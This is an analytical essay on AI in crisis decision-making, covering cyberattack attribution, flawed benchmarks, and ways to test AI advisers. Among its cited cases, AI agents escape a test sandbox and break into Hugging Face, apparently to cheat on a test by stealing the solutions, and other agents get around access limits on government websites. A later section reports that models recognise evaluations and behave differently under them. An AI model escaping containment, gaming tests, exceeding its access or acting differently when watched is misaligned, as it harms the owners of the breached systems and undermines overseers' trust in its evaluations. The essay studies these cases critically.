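Secret intelligence is harder to fake. A government may have intercepted the attackers' messages, broken into their computers beforehand or recruited someone in the office that gave the order. But it must have that access before the attack, and outsiders often can't check its conclusions.

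AI mostly speeds up the reading and comparing. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own computers. A government that discovered this problem during a crisis would lose some of the time it had hoped to save.

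Other steps depend on people. A hosting company may hand over its customer records only after a court order, perhaps from a foreign court, and an informant may be unreachable for a week. An investigation that needs four days to analyse logs and then two weeks to get a foreign company's records takes 18 days. If AI cuts the analysis to four hours, the investigation still takes just over 14 days.

### Tests of language models on attribution

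Rani and Shukla built a system that looks up old reports on hacking groups before naming a suspect. They tested it on 30 reports by security companies that were too recent to be in the models' training data. GPT-4o first extracted the technical evidence from each report, and then one of four models tried to name the group responsible. GPT-4o also did this best, putting the right group first in 63% of cases and the right country first in 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the right country among its top two choices every time.

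These figures overstate the models' accuracy, because each model had three tries at every report and one correct try was enough. A leader would not know which of three answers to believe. If the tries were independent and the reports equally hard, a model with a 63% success rate over three tries would be right only about 28% of the time on a single try. Its tries are probably more alike than that, which would put its single-try rate between 28% and 63%. With only 30 reports, luck could also have moved the 63% by more than 15 points in either direction.

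The test also used evidence that security companies had already collected and sorted, and it treated their conclusions as the correct answers. In the first hours of an attack, an AI adviser would instead have raw logs and contradictory reports.

Readers could not tell from the models' explanations whether the answers were right. Rani and Shukla had GPT-4o grade the explanations, which averaged 8.87 out of 10 for fluency. In one wrong answer, the system attributed the work of APT28 to APT29 and gave sensible reasons based on the group's usual targets and methods. Both groups are Russian, so the answer was still right about the country.

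Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested 15 models on a wider range of tasks. GPT-5 did best, linking evidence to the correct group 89% of the time and to the correct campaign 71% of the time. It was worse at detecting false flags, which are clues planted to shift blame. It scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines the share of false flags a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. If both shares were 68%, the model would miss about a third of false flags, and about a third of its warnings would be wrong. The other models scored between 0.29 and 0.67.

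Meng and colleagues found that models often attribute an attack to a group because somebody used software associated with that group. Models' answers also change when their sources disagree. For example, one system attributed the same incident to two different groups because its source reports were inconsistent.

Benchmarks can make models look more capable than they would be at work. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) criticises CTIBench and a related benchmark because GPT models wrote most of the attack scenarios, which are too technical for people responding in the first hour. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) is more realistic because models have to pick out relevant articles, follow leads and draft a report on the attacker and the cause, and because security researchers supplied the reference answers. A survey, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*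 (2026), reports that models picked out articles adequately but that none met analysts' standards for complex attributions. All these tests used models that are now at least a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

Every culprit in Rani and Shukla's test belonged to a known group, a limitation that a better model would not fix. Their system is designed to choose from a list such as MITRE's catalogue, which contains more than 150 groups. In two of the best-documented cases of a mysterious intrusion, the culprit would not have been on such a list.

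### Solar Sunrise and Olympic Destroyer

In early February 1998, intruders started breaking into unclassified American military computers. The United States was moving forces to the Gulf for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected Iraq. Investigators called the intrusions Solar Sunrise, and the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, described them as the most organised and systematic attack on the Pentagon's computers so far.

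On 25 February, just over three weeks after the intrusions began, the FBI searched the homes of two teenagers in California. Israeli police arrested their 18-year-old mentor, Ehud Tenenbaum, in March. The timing was a coincidence, and the Emirati provider was just one of the places the teenagers had routed their traffic through. An AI system trained on the history of state hacking would have flagged both facts as suspicious too.

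The Olympic Destroyer malware contained deliberately misleading clues about who made it. On 9 February 2018, it disrupted the website, Wi-Fi and ticketing of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony. Security companies soon found code in it resembling that of North Korean and Chinese groups. By 24 February, the Washington Post had reported that American intelligence officials blamed Russian military intelligence and thought it had tried to frame North Korea. On 8 March, the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged a hidden part of one file to match a North Korean program. In October 2020, the United States charged six Russian officers over this and other attacks.

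An AI model that compared code in the first days would probably have blamed North Korea, based on an exact match. Kaspersky showed that the match was forged by checking whether the matching part was consistent with the rest of the file. Software could have done this check in minutes if someone had thought to request it. Establishing that Russia was responsible was much harder.

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

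The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. When the company disclosed it on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. It had informed the police but did not know which model powered the agents or who was running them. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as one of the first known cyberattacks driven by an AI agent, with no culprit yet identified.

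That same day OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents had escaped from the isolated test environment. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to investigate odd behaviour in the test. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

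| Case | Early suspicion | Source | What identified it | Time from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Teenagers in California and Israel | Police tracing and searches | Just over three weeks |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea, among others | Russian military intelligence | Secret intelligence and forensic work | 15 days for a leaked assessment, 32 months for charges |
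| Hugging Face, 2026 | Nobody by name | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's check of its own systems | Nine days |

The Hugging Face intrusion was the quickest of these to be attributed, and the attribution depended on the culprit coming forward. AI had reconstructed the intrusion within hours, but the reconstruction was not enough to identify the source. Comparing two companies' records was the decisive step, and a hostile state would have had no reason to share its records.

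The motive was also unusual. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face concludes that the agent was trying to cheat on its test by stealing the solutions. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Investigators normally assume that somebody chose the target for a reason, and try to work backwards from the target to that person. Here they would have looked for someone who wanted Hugging Face's data, but no such person existed.

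Suppose the agents had broken into a defence ministry's supplier during a crisis. Between 13 and 20 July, the ministry's government would have known that a skilled intruder had moved very quickly through several internal systems and taken credentials. It might have inferred that a rival state was spying or preparing to disable something before an attack. Even a correct attribution could have misled it. If officials in Beijing had traced such an intrusion to an American AI company, they might have assumed that the US government was behind it.

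If an AI adviser had been asked which of four rival states was responsible, any choice would have been wrong. The possible answers should also include an accident caused by a company's software and someone not yet known.

### Agents on government websites

Such accidents have already affected governments. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, without permission. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language article that relays the Associated Press, the agent got around access restrictions, and OpenAI told the Australian government only on 10 September. The company reported no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

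Spies often target health data. If Australian officials had noticed the intrusion in June, they might well have suspected a state, and they would have had to wait about three months for OpenAI's explanation.

In August, former American officials warned that AI agents might also break into US government systems unintentionally, according to DiMolfetta's *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (2026). In late September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had behaved inappropriately on several American government sites that summer. One used login details it had found online to get data from the Census Bureau. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that the company had informed the agencies in the preceding weeks and did not consider any of the incidents a breach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,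 called the company's review of its agents' internet use "extensive and ongoing", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites in New Model* (2026).

Outside researchers pieced together more of this activity from public records of web requests. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found crude, failed hacking attempts against a US Education Department site and Canada's national archives, and aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House and the Departments of War and Justice, among others. They found no case of an agent reaching non-public information.

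Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that Transluce, the research organisation that published the findings, could not establish whether OpenAI's agents were responsible for all of these incidents. This was in peacetime, with a cooperative company and weeks to investigate. During a confrontation, officials could easily mistake a burst of automated probing of the War Department's websites for a rival's reconnaissance. The incident channel that the US and China agreed to set up could help, but only if the company whose agents are responsible has noticed what they did.

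### Five clues from one toolkit

Clues with a common origin can mislead investigators, much as sensors with a shared fault can mislead a warning crew. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that state B carried out an attack, and then find a clue that is four times as likely if B is guilty as if someone else is. The odds that B is guilty rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or an 80% chance.

Four more clues of the same strength turn up. If all five are independent, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But perhaps the code, the file names, the language settings, the server configuration and the order of the intruder's steps all come from one toolkit that B's hackers have used before. Anyone who copied the toolkit would have left all five clues. Once officials have seen the first, the other four are about equally likely whoever is guilty, so they barely change the odds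 and the estimate should stay near 80%.

| Evidence against state B | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One clue | 80% | 31% |
| Five clues from one copied toolkit | 80% | 31% |
| The toolkit and one independent clue | 94% | 64% |
| Five independent clues | 99.9% | 99% |

The last column shows that the starting estimate matters here, as it did for missile alarms. In February 1998, American officials who already suspected Iraq because of the Gulf crisis would have counted the crisis twice if they had also treated the timing of the intrusions as a clue.

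Even the 80% assumes that few impostors use B's toolkit. If copying became so easy that the clue was only twice as likely if B was guilty as if it wasn't, the clue would raise the probability of B's guilt from 50% to only 67%. AI may be making imitation easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) report that when AI agents posed as five known groups, 55–80% of the agents' observed techniques matched those groups' published profiles.

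A language model is prone to this error because it reads reports about the attack rather than the files themselves. If ten security companies write that an attack resembles North Korea's work, the model may treat their reports as ten independent pieces of evidence, even though all ten companies examined the same code. Asking whether one person could have produced all of the clues by copying one thing helps to expose the problem. An independent clue, such as an intercepted message, is stronger evidence than the other four clues from the toolkit combined.

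### From the wrong name to a wider conflict

In a hypothetical crisis, a cyberattack cuts power to state A's capital during a tense dispute with state B. An AI system attributes the attack to B with 99.9% confidence, based on a copied toolkit. A's leader orders a cyberattack on B's railways, intending a proportionate response.

B had nothing to do with the blackout, so its leaders see an unprovoked attack on the railways that carry their army. They may conclude that A invented or staged the blackout as a pretext. If they retaliate or put their forces on alert, the two sides can enter the same spiral as the rival states with simultaneous exercises.

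B's denial would hardly help, because guilty states deny cyberattacks too. B could make its denial more convincing by handing over logs or inviting investigators in, but governments are reluctant to show a rival their networks during a confrontation.

The danger is greatest if the attack affects warning satellites or the networks that control nuclear weapons. A government that thinks it is losing its ability to detect or respond to a nuclear strike has less time to wait for better evidence and more reason to assume the worst about who was behind the cyberattack.

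### Restraint so far

States have usually reacted to cyberattacks much more slowly and mildly than this. The United States did not bomb Iraq over Solar Sunrise, although it suspected Iraq and had forces ready. It answered Olympic Destroyer with criminal charges. After hackers severely damaged Sony Pictures' computers in November 2014, the FBI took 25 days to blame North Korea, and President Barack Obama imposed new sanctions two weeks later.

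Broader research has reached similar conclusions. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) summarise a growing number of case studies, experiments and wargames that find little or no evidence that cyber operations increase violence in a crisis. The Texas National Security Review's *Introduction* adds that the use of cyber and other new technologies in the war in Ukraine has not led to nuclear escalation so far. There are exceptions. In May 2019, for example, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

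The effect of faster attribution by AI depends on why states have held back. If they held back because attribution took weeks, AI could remove a useful delay. Speed should make less difference if the reason was that few cyberattacks kill anyone or do lasting damage. The Sony case supports the second explanation, since Obama had a named culprit and still chose sanctions. But none of these attacks blacked out a capital or disabled a nuclear warning system, so they are weaker evidence of how a leader would respond to an attack that did.

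A government can still restore power and isolate networks while it delays naming an attacker. Hugging Face similarly closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials before it had any idea who the intruder was.

### Cyber operations in nuclear wargames

Schneider and colleagues tested the most dangerous case by having 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The organisers randomly chose which teams to give a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, and which to tell that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. Some teams were in both groups and some were in neither. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a region. In the second, it invaded and readied its nuclear forces.

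No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% of teams did in the second. The second scenario's results contradict the usual fear that a vulnerable state will strike early.

| Team's situation | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon, not vulnerable | 21% |
| Had the cyber weapon and was vulnerable | 11% |
| Vulnerable, without the cyber weapon | 0% |
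| Neither | 0% |

These percentages come from about ten teams at most. Still, if half of all teams had the cyber weapon and it had no effect on whether they used nuclear weapons, the chance that all nine or ten teams that used nuclear weapons also had the cyber weapon is about one in 500 or less.

Vulnerability to cyberattack mostly made players cautious. Some doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work, and about half or more of the vulnerable players without a cyber weapon thought the vulnerability had encouraged nuclear restraint. But some vulnerable teams gave junior commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate the decision, so that a cyberattack could not stop them from retaliating. Both measures make an accidental launch more likely.

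Teams with the cyber weapon were overconfident. More than 80% of them used it in the second scenario, although the organisers had warned them that its effects might not last. Over 30% of the teams without the weapon still included one in their plans. Of 43 teams that planned to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, 39 relied at least partly on a cyberattack.

Many players also thought a cyberattack was less likely to escalate the crisis because the enemy might not be able to tell who was responsible. But an enemy attacked in the middle of a dispute with them would hardly have suspected anyone else. AI might discourage such attacks by making attribution faster and more reliable, but leaders would be quicker to retaliate against the wrong state if it only made attribution look more reliable.

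The game can't show which would happen, because teams always knew who their adversary was and had no live opponent to retaliate against them. No published game seems to have tested how leaders decide when they have an hour to respond to an attack of uncertain origin and an AI confidently attributes it.

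## Testing crisis advice in peacetime

When an AI system reports a suspected attack, a leader's staff can check some of the report within minutes by opening the intelligence document it cites, redoing a calculation or telephoning the radar station. But nobody can check in that time whether a rival intends to attack or what would happen if the leader chose differently, and the decision usually depends on those two judgements.

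In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) explain why AI is hard to test in foreign policy. Governments hide their intentions and sometimes fake them. Leaders pursue several aims at once, so people disagree about what counts as success, and the results of a decision may take years to appear. Pozniak and Sania therefore recommend checking the steps behind the advice, such as whether the system cites its evidence accurately and whether it offers options that avoid escalation. Such checks would catch many errors, but an analyst can cite every report accurately and still misjudge a rival, as Israel's analysts did in 1973.

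Most of a leader's confidence in AI advice has to come from earlier tests, and few of these are public. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of papers published since 2018, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI on statecraft. Seven of the 12 used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. Governments may also run secret tests.

### Replaying past crises

One way to test an AI adviser is to give it only what leaders knew on a certain day and compare its advice with what happened next. But the model's training data may include what happened next, and *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* notes that telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably prevent this hindsight leakage. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes a game based on the Cuban Missile Crisis in which language models played the two sides and 93% of all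 paths ended in de-escalation. Language models are trained on many accounts of how that crisis ended, so the result is weak evidence that they would find a peaceful way out of a new one.

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on English books and records from 1700 to 1913. If no later information gets into the training text, a researcher could ask this model for advice on the crisis of July 1914 without any risk that its answers draw on knowledge of the First World War. Such information gets in through things like library stamps and editors' notes, which the team had to remove. The paper cites another team's larger model that was supposed to contain no knowledge from after 1930 but could name the American president of 1936.

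The 1913 model is also not very capable. It got 27.9% on a hard multiple-choice science test where guessing would earn about 25%, while a smaller modern model got 51.6%. Part of that gap exists because the questions assume modern science. Even so, bad advice from the 1913 model about July 1914 would be weak evidence about the model a government would use today.

Researchers can avoid this trade-off by using a crisis that began after a modern model's training ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, using the first week of the war with Iran. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave several models only news articles published before each moment, and asked 42 questions whose answers later events would reveal. On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave a lot of weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva.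 Claude's answer was that the American build-up had gone too far for diplomacy to remain the main strategy. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones.

Some later knowledge may have entered even this test. The paper presents one answer as a response to the events of 28 February, but that answer discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Supreme Leader, which the paper's timeline puts on 3 March. The researchers also chose the moments and questions afterwards, when they knew which events had mattered. Because all 42 questions concern one war, a model that misunderstood that war could get many of them wrong for the same reason.

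The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, proposes replaying the Cuban crisis, the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 in simulations (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025, *Technological complexity and risk reduction*). Researchers would change one thing at a time, such as the accuracy of the intelligence, to see whether the crisis would have gone differently. But any result would follow from the designers' assumptions about how leaders behave. The simulations also need accurate facts, and the paper wrongly attributes the 1983 alarm, which came from satellites, to a misread radar.

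### Exercises with people and a live adviser

Replays test the AI's advice but not what people do with it. Testing that requires an exercise in which officials question a working AI system and it responds. The Air Force's DASH experiments did something similar with battle planners. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that the Pentagon was already trying out language models in simulated conflicts in 2023. Neither effort tested a head of government's decision.

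The ELN has come closer with a "digital twin", an engineering term for a virtual copy of a real system, updated with live data. Its prototype is simpler and runs one fixed nuclear crisis. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where groups of analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers went through the crisis three times. In the first round, they had ordinary intelligence and diplomatic options. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruptions. In the third, the software also warned participants when bias might affect their judgement, without recommending what to do.

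Participants said they tended to welcome the AI's output when it agreed with them ("It confirmed what we were already thinking") and to set it aside when it didn't. Few groups identified moments when users would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they would notice a mistake. If leaders behave the same way, AI advice will influence them most when they have already made up their minds and least when it could correct an error.

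The workshop can't show how common this is. Pogrebna and Paul report participants' reflections but give no figures on their decisions, and they did not set out to test the AI's accuracy. Every group also played the same crisis in the same order, so people who did better in the third round might have improved because they had learned the story. Using a different crisis in each round and varying the order of the conditions would help separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of practice.

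Pozniak and Sania recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI. A convincing comparison needs many participants. If AI advice cut the share of teams making a serious error from 30% to 10%, an experiment would need about 60 teams with the AI and 60 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Experiments of this size are feasible, since Schneider and colleagues recruited 115 teams for their cyber wargame, but they are far from normal practice. League and Dawson write that most of the wargames they reviewed that claimed to be analytic had too few control runs and did not properly quantify statistical significance.

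### Large sets of simulated crises

Simulations without people are much cheaper. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and counted each model's attacks on civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The law of war prohibits attacks on civilian objects, so Drinkall could count violations without claiming that the crises had a correct strategy.

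The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on. Their average on Drinkall's casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test with only one decision per model would not have shown this increase.

Researchers can also compare a simulation with the historical record. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland. It matches the simulation's eight possible actions to categories in a database of international crises, then compares the models' choices with those of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. This can reveal that a model behaves unlike any government on record, but a match doesn't show that the model's advice is good, because some of those governments made terrible decisions.

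### Running silently beside the staff

In silent running, the AI system receives the same live information as the human staff and records its assessments, but nobody sees them until the event is over. Hospitals test medical AI this way. In 2022 Jethro Kwong and colleagues described a silent trial of a model that predicts which infants have a blocked kidney. On earlier data, the model ranked a random affected infant above a random unaffected one 90% of the time. In the silent trial this fell to 50%, no better than chance, partly because the new patients differed in age and their scans were in a different format. The team corrected the problems, and the model did well in later trials. Its mistakes put no patient at risk, because the doctors hadn't seen its predictions.

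Crises occur much less often than infants fall sick, but missile-warning crews see many routine events. In the late 1980s they observed up to 600 launches a year, so a silent system could have processed up to 3,000 in five years. Serious warnings accumulate far more slowly. Threat assessment conferences took place about once every 137 days in 1979 and 1980, and at that rate a system would need more than 22 years to observe 60 of them.

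Silent running would be most useful for testing assessments that staff can later check, such as whether an object was a missile and where it was going. It is less useful for testing judgments about a rival's intentions, because a rival that doesn't attack may have planned to and then changed its mind. Since nobody sees the advice during the test, the results also can't show whether people would have trusted the advice too much.

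### What a clean record can prove

A government that ran 60 exercises without a single failure might feel confident in its adviser. But if the system really failed 5% of the time, it would still have about a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 independent exercises without a failure. The record therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 5%. The general formula for the highest rate that *n* successes in a row leave open is:

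1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 exercises.

| Exercises without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | 14 months |
| 300 | 1.0% | Nearly 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |

A single failure among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%. The difference between a 5% and a 0.1% failure rate matters in practice. American officers evaluated about 100 possible threats a year in 1979 and 1980. An adviser with a 5% failure rate would have got about five wrong each year, compared with about one per decade at 0.1%.

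A team can run 3,000 simulations in days, but the runs are seldom independent. If the team writes 60 scenarios and runs 50 slightly different versions of each, the model may handle all 50 versions of a scenario in the same way. The 3,000 runs would then provide little more evidence than 60. Drinkall's 90 simulations amount to ten per model per region, so even if a model had never failed in one region, its true failure rate there could still have been as high as 26%.

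The formula also assumes that the system and the kind of crisis stay the same, but developers often replace their models. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier CSIS study, found that Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the models most prone to escalation, but when Payne ran his nuclear games about a year later, he used Gemini 3. If the Pentagon had spent years building a record of exercises with Claude, its decision to drop Anthropic in 2026 would have made much of that record irrelevant. A government can rerun its simulations on a new model overnight, but it would have to bring the officials back to repeat the exercises.

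Test results can also mislead when a real crisis is of a new kind. Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of crises like those in its tests and 20% of crises unlike them. If one real crisis in 20 is of a new kind, the overall failure rate will be about 1.1%, roughly 11 times the rate in the tests. More tests on familiar crises wouldn't reduce it. Planners would do better to include some unfamiliar scenarios in their exercises, such as an intrusion that nobody ordered, even though they can't anticipate every surprise.

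### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute asked two of Anthropic's models, after an interaction, whether they had been in an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. A tester who relied on unprompted remarks would have thought the problem was shrinking, because the newer model mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for the older one.

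Other researchers have looked for signs of this recognition inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, it would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they act on it.

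Two 2025 studies suggest that models sometimes behave differently when they think they are being tested. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. This changed their behaviour on safety tests, though the size and direction of the change differed between models. Bronson Schoen and colleagues edited models' written reasoning to add or remove passages about being tested, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Neither study tested crisis advice, so the effect there is unknown.

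The gap between a model's failure rates in exercises and in real crises could be large. A model might recognise 45% of its exercises and never fail in those, but fail 4% of the time when it treats the situation as real. Its exercises would then show a failure rate of 2.2%, about half the true rate. If it recognised every exercise, even 3,000 of them would show no failures.

Silent running helps because the information is real. But a model could also make the opposite mistake and classify a real crisis as an exercise, because almost every nuclear crisis it has processed was a test, a game or a piece of history. Some models that normally refuse to advise on a nuclear launch will do so in a game, so they might also do so in a real alarm that they misclassified as a game.

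### Playbooks and the timetables of 1914

Since these tests leave so much doubt about advice that a model composes during a crisis, a government could have most of the advice written beforehand. People would review the responses and collect them in a playbook that states the conditions for using each.

AI would do much of the early work, such as drafting responses to a blackout during a border dispute and then playing the rival to look for ways each response might fail. Diplomats, lawyers and officers would spend weeks reviewing the drafts, rejecting some and rewriting others. During the crisis, the system would only report which conditions hold and which reviewed responses match them. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project, awarded to Scale AI and other companies in 2025, could help with drafting. Drinkall describes it as a system for producing draft plans and running automated wargames on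 them.

This makes the advice easier to check if people can observe the conditions. An officer can quickly confirm that "two independent sensors have detected launches", but not that "the enemy has decided to attack". If a playbook includes conditions of the second kind, its advice still depends on a judgement that can't be checked, and that judgement is harder to notice.

The system can also misjudge whether a situation meets the conditions for a response. If a response depends on six conditions and the system judges each one correctly 95% of the time, it will get all six right only about 74% of the time, assuming independent errors. A playbook also can't cover every situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations, which a team could review in a few months, but 20 allow more than a million. The system therefore needs to be able to report that nothing matches, instead of offering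 the nearest response as if it fitted. Planners would also have to keep the conditions secret, because a rival who knew them could fake the ones that trigger a particular response.

The great powers' mobilisation plans in 1914 were something like playbooks, with timetables for the thousands of trains that would carry armies to the borders. On 29 July, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia cancelled a general mobilisation and ordered a partial one against Austria-Hungary alone. His generals had no workable plan for that and warned that improvising one would wreck any later general mobilisation, and the next day he gave in and ordered the general mobilisation.

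On 1 August the German emperor, Wilhelm II, heard from his ambassador in London that Britain might keep France out of the war, so he wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The year before, Germany had stopped updating its separate plan for an eastern deployment. The message from London turned out to be a misunderstanding, and the army went west.

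Historians disagree about how much the plans caused the war. A. J. P. Taylor blamed the timetables in his 1969 book *War by Timetable*. Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1990 that leaders understood what mobilisation would lead to and chose it anyway. Moltke's claim is also open to doubt, since the general who had headed the army's railway section later wrote that he could have turned the deployment around. But a leader with hours to decide can't easily overrule an expert who says there is no alternative, whether or not the expert is right.

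A playbook that contained only complete plans for war would risk the same trap. Planners could include smaller steps, ways to stop or reverse each one, and the option of waiting while staff collect more evidence. They would also have to keep the less likely plans up to date, a tedious job that AI could make much easier. The leader should still be able to reject every response in the playbook, and exercises could give leaders practice in doing so.

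### Letting users see the system fail

Even a well-tested system will make some mistakes, so its users need practice at catching them. In the launch-warning experiment, seeing the AI fail once brought the launch rate back to about what it was without AI. An older experiment, by Elin Bahner and colleagues in 2008, may help explain why. In it, 24 people ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

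The group was small and its task had checkable answers, and more checking helps only if there is something to check. A government that adopted failure training would also have to show users more than one kind of failure. Users who had seen only false alarms might still miss an attack that the system failed to report. They should also see cases where the AI was right and everyone in the room was wrong, or they may learn to ignore it.

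People are unlikely to remember a single lesson for a whole career. Airport security software addresses this by occasionally inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and showing the screener afterwards that they were fake. Doing the same with a live missile-warning display would be reckless, because simulated missiles on a live display caused the false alarm of November 1979. Crews would need a separate training system, and leaders, who rarely have time for exercises, would at least need to watch their own staff catch a mistake.

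### When to withhold advice or mark it untested

Governments could also restrict what an AI adviser may present in a crisis. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is a partial precedent. It requires new testing after changes to a system, but it covers weapons, not software that only advises a leader.

A similar rule for advisers could require the screen to mark advice as untested if the model has changed since its last exercises or if the crisis is unlike any in its tests. Deciding whether a crisis is new takes judgement, so people outside the team that built the system should probably decide.

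Marks are easy to ignore. Commanders reportedly ignored warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. Withholding advice is harder to bypass, but a strict rule could block advice in most cases. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a rule that required a model to give the same answer all five times would have withheld advice in 57% of cases. A rule that applied only when the answers disagreed about using or threatening nuclear weapons would have withheld it in 24%.

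Such rules make more sense for separate parts of the advice than for the whole system. In a missile alarm, the software could still show that a display and the satellites disagree, because an officer can confirm that in a minute. It would withhold its estimate of the enemy's intentions, and any recommendation to strike, unless it had passed tests on similar alarms. The same restriction should apply to reassuring estimates. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop worried that a confident prediction that war is unlikely could tempt leaders to take bigger risks.

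A president could still order the staff to show the withheld advice. The rule could require the staff to first explain, in one sentence, why the system was withholding it, and to record the order. Staff would also need regular exercises without the AI, since the rule would withhold the AI's advice in unfamiliar crises, when they had the least experience to draw on.
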